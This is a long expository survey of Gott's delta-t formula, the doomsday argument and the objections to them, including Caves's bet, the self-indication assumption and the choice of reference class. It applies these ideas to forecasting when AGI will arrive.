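| Information used | 95% range for Clinton's remaining time in office |
|---|---|
| Time in office so far | 3 to 4,953 days |
| Terms of earlier presidents as well | 72 to 4,295 days |
| Constitutional limits and the chances of death, resignation and re-election | 226 to 2,796 days |

Clinton left office after 2,795 days, so all three ranges were correct. Gott accepts that records of similar cases may give better predictions. He recommends his formula for things with no such records, such as intelligent species.

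For political leaders, there is also more direct evidence that time already in power helps predict how much longer they will hold it. Gott quotes a study of 2,256 leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who found that it was the most reliable predictor of all the variables they examined. Their study does compare leaders who had been in power for different lengths of time, but it covers only leaders, and Bienen and van de Walle did not need the delta t argument to reach their finding.

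### What changes once the age is known

Caves accepts the 95% probability as long as the observer knows that something is in progress but not how old it is. He objects to using the same probability after the observer learns its age.

He imagines a captive who wakes from a drugged sleep to hear a timer ticking. The captive knows that it runs for 30 minutes and then releases poison gas. Before he sees the dial, he can reasonably give an even chance that at least as much time remains as has passed. Then he sees that 20 minutes have passed. Gott's formula still gives an even chance of at least 20 more minutes, but the captive knows that only 10 minutes remain.

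Similarly, the 95% range always contains the true remaining time if the timer has run for between 45 seconds and 29 minutes 15 seconds, and never does otherwise. The 95% is an average over all these readings, so it is of no use to someone who can see the dial.

Most lifetimes are less predictable than the timer's, so an observer needs a prior. When she learns the age, she rules out all shorter lifetimes and rescales the rest, as the railway forecaster did after 2027. If S is her survival function before she learned the age, then

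P(t_future ≥ Y × t_past) = S((1 + Y) × t_past) / S(t_past).

This formula does not use the idea of a random moment. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) also explains why the idea appears to matter in Gott's Bayesian version. A random moment is ten times as likely to fall within something that lasts ten years as within something that lasts one. Finding a thing in progress should therefore multiply the prior by its total duration T, which cancels the likelihood of 1/T. Gott includes the 1/T but leaves out the T. Griffiths and Tenenbaum also halved the weight of a 40-year reign relative to a 20-year one, and the same objection applies if a student is twice as likely to come across the longer reign. Bostrom had already raised the problems of the missing prior and the missing factor of T in a 1997 paper, and Caves found them independently.

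According to Caves, an observer gets Gott's predictions only if, before she knows whether the thing is in progress, her prior on its total duration T is proportional to 1/T². He shows that this is the only prior for which stretching the past and the future by the same factor makes no difference. So he concludes that Gott's rule is the best choice when a thing has no identifiable time scale. Since a constant prior on hazard rates also leads to 1/T², the time-invariant form of Laplace's rule needs the same justification.

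Few things meet this condition. Caves's example is the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. He suggests that a publication's survival may depend on a time scale of about 60 years, roughly a human lifetime, and compares Gott's rule with two methods that use this scale.

| Assumption about *Nature* | Chance of more than 123 further years | Chance of more than 492 further years |
|---|---|---|
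| Gott's rule | 50% | 20% |
| Constant hazard rate of 1/60 a year | 13% | 0.03% |
| Hazard rate that falls with age but keeps the 60-year scale | 31% | 2.9% |

He claims only that such scales exist and change the answer a great deal, not that either alternative is right. AGI has several such scales: the length of task that AI models can complete doubles within months, the growth in computing power may last only until about 2030, and comparable research fields took a median of 75 years to succeed. A forecaster who knows any of these facts has a reason to depart from Gott's figures, though the facts would move the forecast in different directions.

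### Six old dogs

Caves tested whether Gott believed his own probabilities by offering him a bet. In late 1999 he asked people in his department at the University of New Mexico about their pets and made a notarised list of 24 dogs, six of them more than ten years old. By Gott's rule, each of the six had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would die before then, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour.

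By Gott's rule, each bet gave him an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $1,000, so his expected gain was $500 per bet and $3,000 for all six. (Caves gave the total as $6,000 in his first paper and corrected it in his second.) Gott would lose money overall only if he lost at least five of the six bets, which by his rule had a probability of 7/64, or about 11%.

Gott refused the bet, saying "I don't do bets" (*Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet*, Physics World, 2000). He also argued that his formula would hold for all 24 dogs but that Caves had selected the six unfairly (Glanz, *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, 2000). By mid-2008 all six had died without reaching twice the age they were when Caves offered the bet, so he would have won $6,000.

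Gott's reply is more informative than the dogs' deaths, since people already know roughly how long dogs live. He is right that about 95% of the predictions should hold across the whole list, and in 2007 he expected at least 22 of the 24 to succeed. The uncertain cases were two puppies, Brandy and Koko, which might live to more than 40 times their age at the time of the survey. He also wrote that the formula should work for your own dog, because your dog is probably not special, but an owner who knows that her dog is 12 knows that it belongs with the six. Gott had applied the rule to himself in the same way at the age of 46, and predicted that he would live between 1.2 and 1,806 more years.

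### The geyser park

In *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, Monton and Roush (2001) objected that Gott had no right to assume that the human race will not last forever, that some versions of his argument conflict with Bayesian updating, and that the argument is self-refuting. In January 2005, Monton added a note to the paper's online record saying that he now thought Gott was "mostly right", and that it was reasonable to predict from age in Gott's way in the absence of other information.

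Gott answers the first objection by arguing that if *Cats* ran forever, almost everyone who ever saw it would do so when it was nearly as old as the universe, and the audience of 1993 would be extraordinarily early. He treats that audience as a random draw from everyone who will ever see the show, an assumption that also supports the argument from birth rank. Like Laplace's rule, Gott's formula gives no probability to AGI never arriving.

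Monton and Kierland set out the full defence in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006). They imagine a visitor to a park of geysers who knows nothing about how long geysers erupt. Clocks beside two of them show that the first has been erupting for ten minutes and the second for ten years. The visitor would be surprised if the second stopped while she watched, but not if the first did. It therefore seems reasonable to expect the second to last longer.

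They justify the 1/T prior with a result by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who proved that it is the only prior that meets two requirements. The visitor must make the same prediction on a Monday as on a Tuesday. If she learns that she misread the clock and it showed ten years instead of ten minutes, she must keep the numbers in her prediction and change only the unit.

The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks that someone without data on geysers should get some before predicting how long one will last. For all she knows, most geysers stop after ten years and hardly any after ten minutes. Monton and Kierland grant that refusing to predict is not irrational, but they doubt that anyone could keep refusing while watching a geyser that had been erupting for millions of years stop in front of them.

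They have three replies to Caves and to the physicist Ken Olum, who made a similar objection:

- The 1/T prior can describe the geysers that are erupting now. It then already allows for the fact that the visitor is more likely to meet long eruptions, so the missing factor of T is not missing.
- The visitor may know that eruptions are not spread evenly over time. If all the geysers that ever exist are erupting today, long eruptions are no more likely than short ones to be among those she sees.
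- She may be more likely to come across a geyser at one stage of its eruption than at another, and the likelihood is then not 1/T.

The first reply narrows the disagreement, because Caves notes that his 1/T² prior for all things becomes 1/T for things now in progress. He and Monton and Kierland therefore agree on the mathematics, and they agree that Gott's rule should not be used when the observer knows how long such things last. They still disagree about how natural it is to begin without a time scale, though Monton and Kierland concede that Jaynes's argument seldom applies in practice, since people nearly always know something about what they are looking at, such as that a geyser is unlikely to outlast the sun.

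They end up defending a weaker claim than Gott's formula, which is that in many circumstances a greater age makes a longer remaining time more likely. A couple who have been married for years will probably stay together longer than a couple who married a few weeks ago, though not by the amount Gott's formula gives. In other cases, such as adult humans, a greater age shortens the expected remaining time. The prior determines whether the expected remaining time grows or shrinks with age, so a forecaster of AGI can't get a number from this weaker claim until she has chosen a prior.

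The formula can also lead to contradictions under complete ignorance. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) considers two plays, A and B, of which A has run longer. If A has run for 100 weeks and B for 10, Gott's formula gives A a 91% chance of running for at least another 10 weeks, and B a 50% chance. But the two plays have also been running together for 10 weeks, so the formula gives the same 50% chance that both will run for at least another 10, which implies that A is certain to be running if B is. If the plays were independent, the chance for both would be 45%. Laplace's rule had the same problem with AGI and the harder goal of AGI that has also run a car factory. In both cases, the forecaster has to decide which description of the wait the formula applies to.

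### Right on average and wrong in each case

Ord explains how the estimate can do well in tests and still be poor. Suppose we estimate each person's remaining life once a year, always using their current age as the estimate. For someone who lives to 80, the estimate is too low every year before 40 and too high every year after. The same is true for any lifespan, with the change at its midpoint. Across any population, therefore, half the estimates are too low and half are too high, whatever the distribution of lifespans. Ord calls such an estimate well calibrated.

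An estimate based on age alone can still be very inaccurate. For someone who lives to 80, the estimate at age 20 is 20 more years, when 60 remain. At age 70, it is 70 more years, when 10 remain. Averaged over a life, the error is half the lifespan, or 40 years for this person. Life tables also give a median remaining time for each age. These medians are too high as often as they are too low, but they are usually much closer to the actual remaining time. The two estimates are the same only if lifespans follow the Pareto distribution that Gott's formula assumes.

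Gott's figures for humans fit this explanation. He calculated from population and mortality tables that his 95% ranges would be right for 96% of the people alive in 1993. The success rate was highest for the middle-aged and lower for the very young and very old.

A theatre critic who predicted the runs of hundreds of shows could benefit from this balance, because she would overestimate and underestimate equally often. A forecaster of AGI has only one wait to predict. Her estimates also balance over the whole wait, but all the overestimates come in its second half.

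### Asking again every year

Suppose that AGI arrives in 2040, 84 years after Dartmouth, and that someone applies Gott's formula again and again until then.

| Year | Median remaining time by Gott's formula | True remaining time | Chance given to AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 10 years | 74 years | 50% |
| 1998 | 42 years | 42 years | 19% |
| 2026 | 70 years | 14 years | 12.5% |
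| 2039 | 83 years | 1 year | 11% |

The formula gives the right median only once, halfway through the wait. After that, its error grows every year and is largest just before AGI arrives, when the formula also gives the lowest probability of AGI arriving soon.

Monton and Kierland show that this repeated use of Gott's formula involves no mistake in updating. When a geyser has been erupting for 10 minutes, the formula gives a 10/x chance that the eruption will last more than x minutes in total. If it is still erupting at 20 minutes, dividing by the 10/20 chance of lasting that long gives 20/x. Someone who arrives at 20 minutes and applies the formula for the first time gets the same answer.

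Like Gott's formula, any forecast whose hazard rate only falls gives the event its lowest chance just before it happens. If the event really had such a hazard rate, no forecast could do better. The yearly forecasts in the table are not separate tests of the formula, because the same arrival date determines how wrong each one is.

But this pattern can do harm if people need to prepare shortly before the event. Suppose a precaution works for ten years, and a government will pay for it only if the event has more than a 50% chance of happening within those ten years. Gott's formula gives a chance of 10/(t_past + 10), which is above 50% only in the first ten years of waiting. After that, a government using the formula would never pay for the precaution, even if the event were about to happen. When age is the only evidence, each year of waiting lowers the chance that the event will happen in the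 next ten, so a warning can come only from other evidence, such as measured progress.

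## The doomsday argument and its critics

Gott's formula uses only the age of a thing, whereas the doomsday argument uses a person's place in the order of human births to raise the estimated probability that the human species will end soon. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of it first, and the philosopher John Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989. Most people who encounter the argument think that something must be wrong with it, but they disagree about what. Bostrom reports in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that he has come across more than a hundred objections, many of which contradict each other.

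### Two urns and two futures

Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* explains Leslie's reasoning with an example of two urns that look the same. One contains ten balls, numbered from 1 to 10, and the other contains a million, from 1 to 1,000,000. Someone chooses an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball from it at random and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 10 from the ten-ball urn and 1 in a million from the other. The draw therefore multiplies the odds that they chose the ten-ball urn by 100,000, raising the probability from 50% to 99.999%.

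Leslie treats each person as a numbered ball drawn from an urn. The number is the person's birth rank, and the urn holds a ball for everyone who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. After considering nuclear war, asteroids and other dangers, a forecaster gives the smaller total a probability of 1%.

If N people are ever born, a person drawn at random has a chance of 1/N of having any particular rank up to N. The forecaster's own rank is therefore a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion, and she multiplies her odds by a thousand:

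odds on the smaller total = (1/99) × 1,000 = 1,000/99,

which is a probability of 91%.

To convert births into years, suppose the population settles at 12 billion and people live for 80 years, so that 150 million are born each year. The smaller total leaves about 670 years, and the larger one about 1.3 million. Before the forecaster considered her birth rank, her median and mean remaining time were both about 1.3 million years. Afterwards, her median was about 670 years, but her mean was still about 120,000 because it depended mostly on the larger total.

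The calculation rests on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason as if drawn at random from all actual observers of one's kind. Leslie argues that people should assume their position is fairly typical unless they have evidence to the contrary. If 200 trillion people will ever live, everyone born so far is among the first 0.05%.

Leslie claims that the human species is more likely to end soon than people thought, but not that it will probably end soon. The final probability depends on the probability they started with.

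| Probability of the smaller total before considering birth rank | Afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% |

He hopes that people who accept the argument will work harder to reduce the dangers, for example through nuclear disarmament or by watching for meteors. Such efforts can lower the starting probability.

A small total number of births doesn't have to mean a catastrophe either. If births fell to a million a year, the remaining 100 billion would take 100,000 years. Humans might also change so much that their descendants no longer count as observers of the same kind. The argument would then be a forecast of when that change happens, rather than of when humans go extinct.

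Some people distrust the argument because it always moves the forecast in the same direction, whatever the evidence about asteroids or wars. *Suspicious arguments regarding cow counting*, an online essay, replies that the argument is meant to correct a bias in the usual way of handling evidence, and such a correction would always move the forecast the same way. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the bias exists.

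Others point out that a Cro-Magnon could have used the argument and would have been badly wrong. Bostrom accepts this but thinks a method should be judged by how well it works for everyone who uses it. If every human who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth, 90% will be right. His critics Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver imagined a population that dies out after 1,000 members, each of whom guesses that the total is at most twice their own rank. Only 501 of them are right, which is hardly better than a coin toss. But if each guesses that the total is at most three times their rank, 667 are right. As with Gott's formula, the guesses do well across the whole population, but the people who lived first are all wrong.

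### What it adds to Gott's rule

Gott's rule produces a forecast from age alone because it has a particular prior built in. In Leslie's version, the forecaster supplies a prior based on what she knows about the dangers, and the argument shifts it toward earlier extinction. A forecaster with good evidence that the species is safe can therefore remain fairly confident after the shift.

The two also differ in whether they use calendar time or births. Gott's rule gives a 200,000-year-old species a median of 200,000 more years when applied to calendar time. It gives a median of 100 billion more births when applied to births, or about 670 years at 150 million births a year.

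With more than two possible totals, the forecaster divides the prior density of each total N by N and rescales the results to 100%. If she had a Pareto distribution for the total before considering her birth rank, with exponent α, dividing by N raises the exponent to α + 1. For α = 1, her median falls from another 100 billion births to another 41 billion, or from about 670 years to 280. The median number of births still to come grows in proportion to the births so far both before and after this adjustment, but it grows more slowly after it.

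Her confidence in an early end does not keep rising as more people are born. In the case with two totals, the 150-billionth human would start with the same 1% prior, multiply the odds by the same factor of a thousand, and also get a 91% probability for the smaller total. The median remaining time would shrink by one year each year until the 200-billionth birth. If births continued after that, the smaller total would be ruled out and the median would jump to 1.3 million years.

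Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, thinks that a sensible prior for how long our species will last has two peaks. We now have the technology to destroy ourselves and might do so soon, but if we get through this period we may colonise the galaxy and last a very long time. The number of people who lived before we had that technology has little effect on either outcome.

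### A draw that nobody made

Someone who has drawn a ball from one of the urns but has not yet looked at its number can say that the chance of a 7 is 1 in 10 if the urn is the small one. Nobody has ever been in that position with their birth rank, because people learn roughly when in history they live well before they think about how long the species will last.

*The Doomsday Argument* examines whether imagining such a moment is enough. The forecaster would have to know everything she now knows about nuclear weapons and asteroids, but have no idea whether she was the thousandth human or the 100-billionth. Bostrom tries to construct a case in which scientists find evidence that humans are one of a million similar species, the rest of them alien. Nobody would then know their rank among all observers, but they would still know their rank among humans, so a sceptic could refuse to treat their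 human rank as random. Bostrom concludes that without a better case, people who don't already find the argument convincing need not accept its probabilities.

Ronald Pisaturo makes a related objection about the prior. The formula needs a prior for the total duration of the species, or for the total number of births. But when people estimate the danger from nuclear war or pandemics, they estimate how long the species will last from now, which already takes our current position into account. Applying the formula to that estimate is like looking at ball number 7 from the urn, judging how many higher-numbered balls are left, and then using the number 7 again to revise the judgement.

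The problem is that the result in the worked case depends on what the 1% means. Suppose it is the chance that only another 100 billion people will be born, and the forecaster thinks this chance is independent of how many were born before. Then learning her birth rank gives her no reason to change it. She reaches 91% only if the 1% is instead the chance that the total will be 200 billion, judged as if she did not know how many of those people had already been born.

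A defender can reply that everyone knows about the first 100 billion births, so "100 billion more" and "200 billion in all" describe the same future. On Bostrom's account, someone who accepts the doomsday argument claims that people have overlooked an implication of what they already know, not that she has new information. Ordinary estimates of risk are based on weapons and asteroids, not on whether we are typical. That would answer the charge of counting the same fact twice. But she still needs the prior of an imaginary person who knows about nuclear weapons but not when she lives, and I find it hard to say what that prior should be.

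Pisaturo also argues that in every known real case, what we know about ourselves contradicts the self-sampling assumption. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects to both Gott and Leslie on similar grounds. He treats the claim that we are a random draw as empirical and testable, and argues that it fails the tests.

Bostrom answers that the self-sampling assumption is a rule for assigning probabilities, not a claim that a physical process put people into history at random. Someone on the Stockholm underground with a Swedish passport has no reason to think she is probably American, although there are more Americans. But if she did not know which country was larger, being Swedish would be some evidence that Sweden was, and her passport would not weaken that evidence. The example explains how someone can know a great deal about herself and still reason as if drawn at random, but it gives Sober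 no reason to accept the rule for birth ranks.

### Who belongs in the urn

To draw an observer at random, we have to decide who counts as one. The class might include only humans with minds much like ours, all humans, or intelligent machines and aliens as well. Leslie thought the choice made little difference to the forecast for the next few centuries, partly because he saw little chance that machines would take over human thinking in that time. Bostrom replied that many people who had thought seriously about the matter disagreed.

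Leslie also held that people may choose the class to suit their question, just as they may ask about the red balls in an urn or about the red and pink ones together. But different choices give incompatible answers to the same question. Bostrom compares the class of all humans with the class of humans who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. A reader of this paragraph belongs to both. Assume that both classes will end at the same time, with a 25% chance that this happens before 2100. The totals below are invented.

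| Class | Total if the end comes before 2100 | Total if it comes later | Probability of an end before 2100, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humans | 110 billion | 220 billion | 40% |
| Humans who know about Crick and Watson | 10 billion | 110 billion | 79% |

Leslie thought that adjusting the prior could remove such differences. But both rows are about the same event and start from the same 25%, so no single prior can make them agree.

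Bostrom considers the choice of reference class the argument's main weakness. A class is too wide if it includes rocks and too narrow if it leaves out everyone born before you, but many classes lie between those limits. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, he judges how rigorous such reasoning is by how little it depends on which class is chosen, and the best scientific uses work for almost any reasonable choice. The doomsday argument works only if the people of the distant future belong in the same class as us.

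Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, is not persuaded by this objection. He argues that anyone who reasons from frequencies has to choose a class of cases, often without a clear justification. If that were enough to discredit the doomsday argument, it would discredit much ordinary reasoning too. He is right that the problem is common, and Davidson faced it when he based his rate for AGI on other inventions. But a forecaster can at least check how often inventions in a given class succeeded, and nobody can make a similar check on humans who have not been born.

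The choice of reference class can also produce odd results. In an example from Olum, God tosses a coin and creates ten humans in numbered rooms if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he creates the same ten humans and puts 990 chimpanzees in further rooms. You find that you are human. If chimpanzees belong in your class, the probability of heads is 99%, because on tails you would probably have been a chimpanzee. If they don't, it is 50%. The probability you assign to heads would therefore depend on whether chimpanzees think well enough to belong in your class, even though you already know that you aren't one.

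Leaving out observers who belong in the class causes a different error. Suppose we knew of a million alien species that each produce 200 billion members in all, and a million that each produce 200 trillion. A random observer is a thousand times more likely to belong to a large species than a small one, but an observer in a large species has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among its first 200 billion members. The two factors cancel, leaving our ordinary estimate of our prospects unchanged.

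The same calculation resolves a puzzle about individual lives. If you treat the present minute as a random draw from the minutes of your life after you first heard of the doomsday argument, you seem likely to die before you finish reading about it. But you know roughly how long other people live, and this cancels the shift toward an early death, just as the million small and million large species cancel the shift in their case.

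Olum finds it strange that humanity's prospects should depend on aliens who may be too far away ever to affect us. Bostrom answers that the aliens change only what we should believe about those prospects. In practice we know nothing about how many alien species are small, so the cancellation doesn't help us. If the doomsday argument is otherwise sound, our early birth ranks would be evidence that small species are common.

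### Counting the people who might have existed

The most discussed reply to the doomsday argument relies on the self-indication assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the procedure Haggstrom (2022) describes, one multiplies the prior probability of each possible world by its number of observers, rescales the results to total 100%, and only then takes account of where one finds oneself.

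In the worked example, the larger total has a thousand times as many observers, so its probability first rises from 99% to 99.999%. Taking the forecaster's birth rank into account then multiplies the odds on the smaller total by a thousand.

| | 200 billion births | 200 trillion births |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prior | 1% | 99% |
| After the self-indication assumption | 0.001% | 99.999% |
| After birth rank as well | 1% | 99% |

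The two effects cancel exactly for any prior, because each probability is multiplied by N and then by 1/N. Dennis Dieks raised the objection in 1992, and Kopf, Krtous and Page showed the exact cancellation in 1994. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have found the result independently.

Whether to accept the assumption is harder to settle. Olum defends it with another version of the coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie gives heads a probability of 99%, and Olum gives it 50%.

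Olum then describes two experiments that he thinks everyone would agree about. Both draw from a large pool of volunteers that includes you.

- The experimenter tosses a coin and picks ten volunteers at random if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Being picked makes tails 99% probable, because you were a hundred times more likely to be picked then. When you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of heads goes back to 50%.
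- The experimenter has promised to include you however the coin lands, and fills the other places at random. Being included tells you nothing about the coin. When you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of heads rises from 50% to 99%.

Olum argues that existence is like the experiment without a promise, where everyone in a room can reason in the same way, as they can in God's coin toss. The promise singles out one person. To compare our own existence to the version with the promise, we would have to believe that the world was bound to contain us in particular, while most other people just happened to be created.

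Olum also objects that the doomsday argument would let people influence events they can't control. Suppose that a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would damage the Earth without killing everyone. People make a firm plan to colonise space if it explodes, which would raise the total number of births a thousandfold. The doomsday argument then lowers the chance of an explosion from 90% to less than 1%, because an explosion would make us extraordinarily early among all the people ever born. The plan would have the same effect if the star had already exploded but the light had not yet reached us. According to Olum, Bostrom accepts that such cases follow from the argument but thinks they are less absurd than they look. I think they count heavily against it.

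### The presumptuous philosopher

The self-indication assumption also has strange consequences. In a thought experiment by Bostrom, set in 2100, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two. One implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The evidence favours neither, but a simple experiment would decide between them. A philosopher who accepts the assumption tells the physicists that the experiment is unnecessary, because the second theory has a trillion times as many observers and is therefore a trillion times more likely to be true.

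Birth rank can't cancel this shift, since nobody knows their rank among all the observers in the universe. The assumption also makes an infinite universe certain if its prior probability was above zero. Bostrom thinks it absurd to settle such questions by reasoning alone, and he rejects the assumption.

Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion if the two theories were about equally likely before anyone counted observers, but he suggests that they may not have been. If a stranger asked for a dollar today and promised ten tomorrow, you would probably refuse. You would also refuse if he promised ten million, so you must think the larger promise is less likely to be kept, roughly in proportion to its size. If theories with more observers start with proportionally lower prior probabilities, the philosopher's conclusion no longer follows, and the physicists should do the experiment. But such a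 prior would also lower the probability of the future with 200 trillion births, which would bring back the doomsday argument's conclusion for a different reason.

Mogensen finds some merit in a different reply, which Bradley Monton made in 2003. The philosopher can use a fact other than her birth rank, such as her location in a region of space that contains the same number of observers under both theories. A random observer is a trillion times less likely to be in that region if the second theory is true, which cancels the shift.

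Joe Carlsmith argues that the self-sampling assumption can be just as presumptuous as the self-indication assumption. Suppose that two theories both put the Earth at the centre of the universe and differ only in how many observers live elsewhere, with far more under the second. Someone who reasons as if drawn at random from all observers would find being on Earth a trillion times more surprising under the second theory, and would tell physicists that the first was almost certainly right. The self-indication assumption favours neither theory in this case.

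The self-indication assumption also gives reason to worry about the future. In 2010 Katja Grace combined it with the idea of a Great Filter, a step that hardly any planet gets past on the way from lifeless matter to a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy. Far more planets produce beings at our stage if that step comes after our stage than if it comes before. Under the assumption, worlds with more observers like us are more likely, so the step is probably still ahead of us.

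Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, reject Olum's defence but also regard the doomsday argument as inconclusive. They think one can consistently reject both the self-indication assumption and the doomsday argument, so a forecaster who finds the assumption incredible need not accept 91%.

### Replies from chance and from importance

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, starts from the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, that people should usually match their beliefs to the chances they know. In an example from Olum, a gambler is about to throw fair dice and will spend any winnings on space colonies. If she accepts the doomsday argument, she should think she will probably lose, even though she knows the dice are fair. Under a principle like Thomas's, she should instead base her expectations on the known odds of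 the dice. Thomas develops a version of the principle that covers some difficult exceptions, and uses it to counter the doomsday argument.

We don't know the chance of extinction the way we know the chances for a fair die. The principle still helps, because a forecaster who is unsure of the chance can average over its possible values. If she gets 1%, her birth rank alone is no reason to replace it with 91%.

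Mogensen also rejects the original argument. We already know that we occupy a particular place and time, and that exactly one observer is there whether the species has a short future or a long one. Given that knowledge, he thinks our birth rank is no evidence for either future.

But Mogensen replaces it with an argument from importance, which he thinks does not have this flaw. If our period is unusually dangerous, and a species that survives it will be safe for a very long time, then people alive now can affect the whole future, and nobody born later will be able to do as much. Mogensen assumes that 10 billion people live in the dangerous period. If the future is short and only 100 billion people are ever born, those 10 billion are the most important 10%. If 100 trillion are born, they are the most important 0.01%. A random person is therefore a thousand times more likely to be among them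 if the future is short, so learning that we are among them raises the probability of a short future from 5% to 98%.

Someone who fully accepts the self-indication assumption could cancel this shift too, since the same 10 billion people have that importance in either future. Mogensen argues that his conclusion still holds when a forecaster considers all the relevant principles. He also suggests a less gloomy alternative, that we become much less confident that we can affect the long-run future at all. I find that more believable than 98%, because our importance is much less certain than our birth rank. We infer our importance from a theory about the next few centuries, and the argument is a reason to doubt that theory.

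### Priors that are not a single number

Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, thinks that the problem with the doomsday argument is how it represents ignorance. Gott's prior for the total number of births, proportional to 1/N, is meant to express complete ignorance of that total. Yet anyone who combines it with a birth rank can be 95% sure that the total will be less than 20 times the births so far. Benétreau-Dupin objects that people shouldn't be able to learn so much from ignorance. He finds that dropping the assumption that we are typical doesn't help, because other assumptions about our place in history also produce a definite prediction.

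He proposes that an ignorant person should hold a family of priors, update each of them, and believe only what they all agree on. He uses priors proportional to 1/N^γ, with γ greater than 1. He states that the upper limit on the total grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so the family as a whole gives no prediction.

For that family, the claim is mistaken. The 95% limit is 20^(1/γ) times the births so far, which is 4.5 times if γ is 2 and approaches 20 times as γ approaches 1, so Gott's limit holds for every prior in the family. The idea does work for a wider family that also includes priors that are flat up to some maximum, however large. If the maximum is a thousand times the births so far, the 95% limit is about 700 times. If it is a million times, the limit is about 500,000 times. Because the limit keeps growing with the maximum, no single limit holds for every prior, and the prediction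 disappears.

Leslie's version still works under this treatment, because it multiplies the odds in every prior by the same factor. If the forecaster can say only that the probability of the smaller total is between 0.1% and 10%, her birth rank raises that range to between 50% and 99%. Benétreau-Dupin answers Leslie with a method that Radford Neal proposed in 2006. Neal updates on everything a person knows about themselves, including all their memories, instead of on birth rank alone. This has the same effect as using the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions together, but it doesn't require choosing a class of observers.

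### The age of the argument

In 1997 P. T. Landsberg and J. N. Dewynne applied the doomsday argument to itself. If we can predict how long the species will last from how long it has lasted, we should be able to predict how long the argument will go unrefuted in the same way. Carter put it forward in 1983, so it is now 43 years old. By Gott's formula, it has an even chance of going unrefuted for another 43 years, but only a 6% chance of doing so for another 670 years, which is the formula's median for humanity's remaining time when we count births. Anyone who trusts the argument should therefore expect someone to refute it long before the species ends.

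The objection that the doomsday argument predicts its own refutation is less damaging than it sounds. A refutation would show that the argument had always been wrong, so the objection amounts to saying that it is probably wrong because most young arguments turn out to be. That is reasonable to believe about a new argument in philosophy, but it does not identify a mistake. People may also stop discussing a sound argument because they get bored with it, and the formula cannot distinguish this from a refutation. The objection applies more clearly to Gott's version than to Leslie's, since a follower of Leslie would first ask how likely the argument was to be sound, and would need more than its age to answer.

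### A random member of AI research

Some people have used the same argument to estimate when AGI will arrive. In a 2018 online discussion, one participant suggested treating yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever work on AI before AGI arrives. The median remaining time is then the time the field takes to double, as it is when Gott's rule is applied to research effort instead of years. The participant took this to be about five years.

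In general, the chance that the field ends within k doublings is

1 − 1/2^k,

which is 50% for one doubling, 75% for two and 88% for three. The participant concluded that AGI would arrive by about 2030, a date that the formula gives a probability of 81%.

As long as the field keeps doubling every five years, the median remaining time until AGI stays at five years. The method would have given a median date of 2023 if used in 2018, and it gives 2031 now. Some people think AGI is already here. If it isn't, the delay is hardly evidence against the method, because the 2018 forecast implied about a one-third chance of waiting at least this long.

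Another participant objected that this kind of reasoning proves too much, since it would give much the same end date for anything that began in the last century. If people count members instead of years, the same reasoning would predict that any growing activity is about to stop. For example, the number of solar panels in the world has doubled every few years for decades. Throughout that time, someone who had just installed one could have concluded that people would probably stop installing them within a few years.

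A defender could point out that about half of the people who make such predictions will be right. Suppose that a field doubles every five years for 70 years and then ends. About half of all its members join in the last five years, and they are right to expect the end within five years. But everyone who made the same forecast in the first 65 years was wrong. The overall success rate doesn't help a forecaster decide whether the current year is one of the last five, because the method gives the same forecast every year.

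A forecaster who knows how long other fields have lasted can do better. Suppose half of all research fields attract 10,000 people before they end, and the other half attract a million. A random researcher is a hundred times more likely to be in a large field than a small one, but only one in a hundred researchers in a large field is among its first 10,000. As with the alien species, the two factors cancel. If she is among the first 10,000 in her field, the chance that it ends early is one half, the same as the share of all fields that do. By the same reasoning, the growth of solar power is no reason to expect its end, and the growth of AI research is not by itself a sign that AGI is one doubling away.

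## How forecasts of advanced AI have moved as the years passed

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some from the 1950s. More than a third predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The spread of predictions was similar among experts, non-experts and people whose predictions had already failed. People often cite the study when they complain that AI is always twenty years away.

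The clustering is weaker evidence against forecasters than critics suggest. Different people made the predictions, so it doesn't show that anyone pushed back their own date. Even someone who gave a median wait of twenty years in 1950, 1970 and 1990 might have made no mistake, because under a constant hazard rate the median wait stays the same. In 1950, that person would have put the probability of sixty years without AI at one in eight, which is low but not absurd. A better test would follow the same people or the same question over several years and collect a full probability distribution each time.

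### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into one distribution and has asked two questions about general AI since 2020. *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* sets the easier standard, now called "weakly general AI". A single system must pass a Turing test by seeming human in conversation. It must also score 90% on a test of common-sense reading, beat three quarters of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

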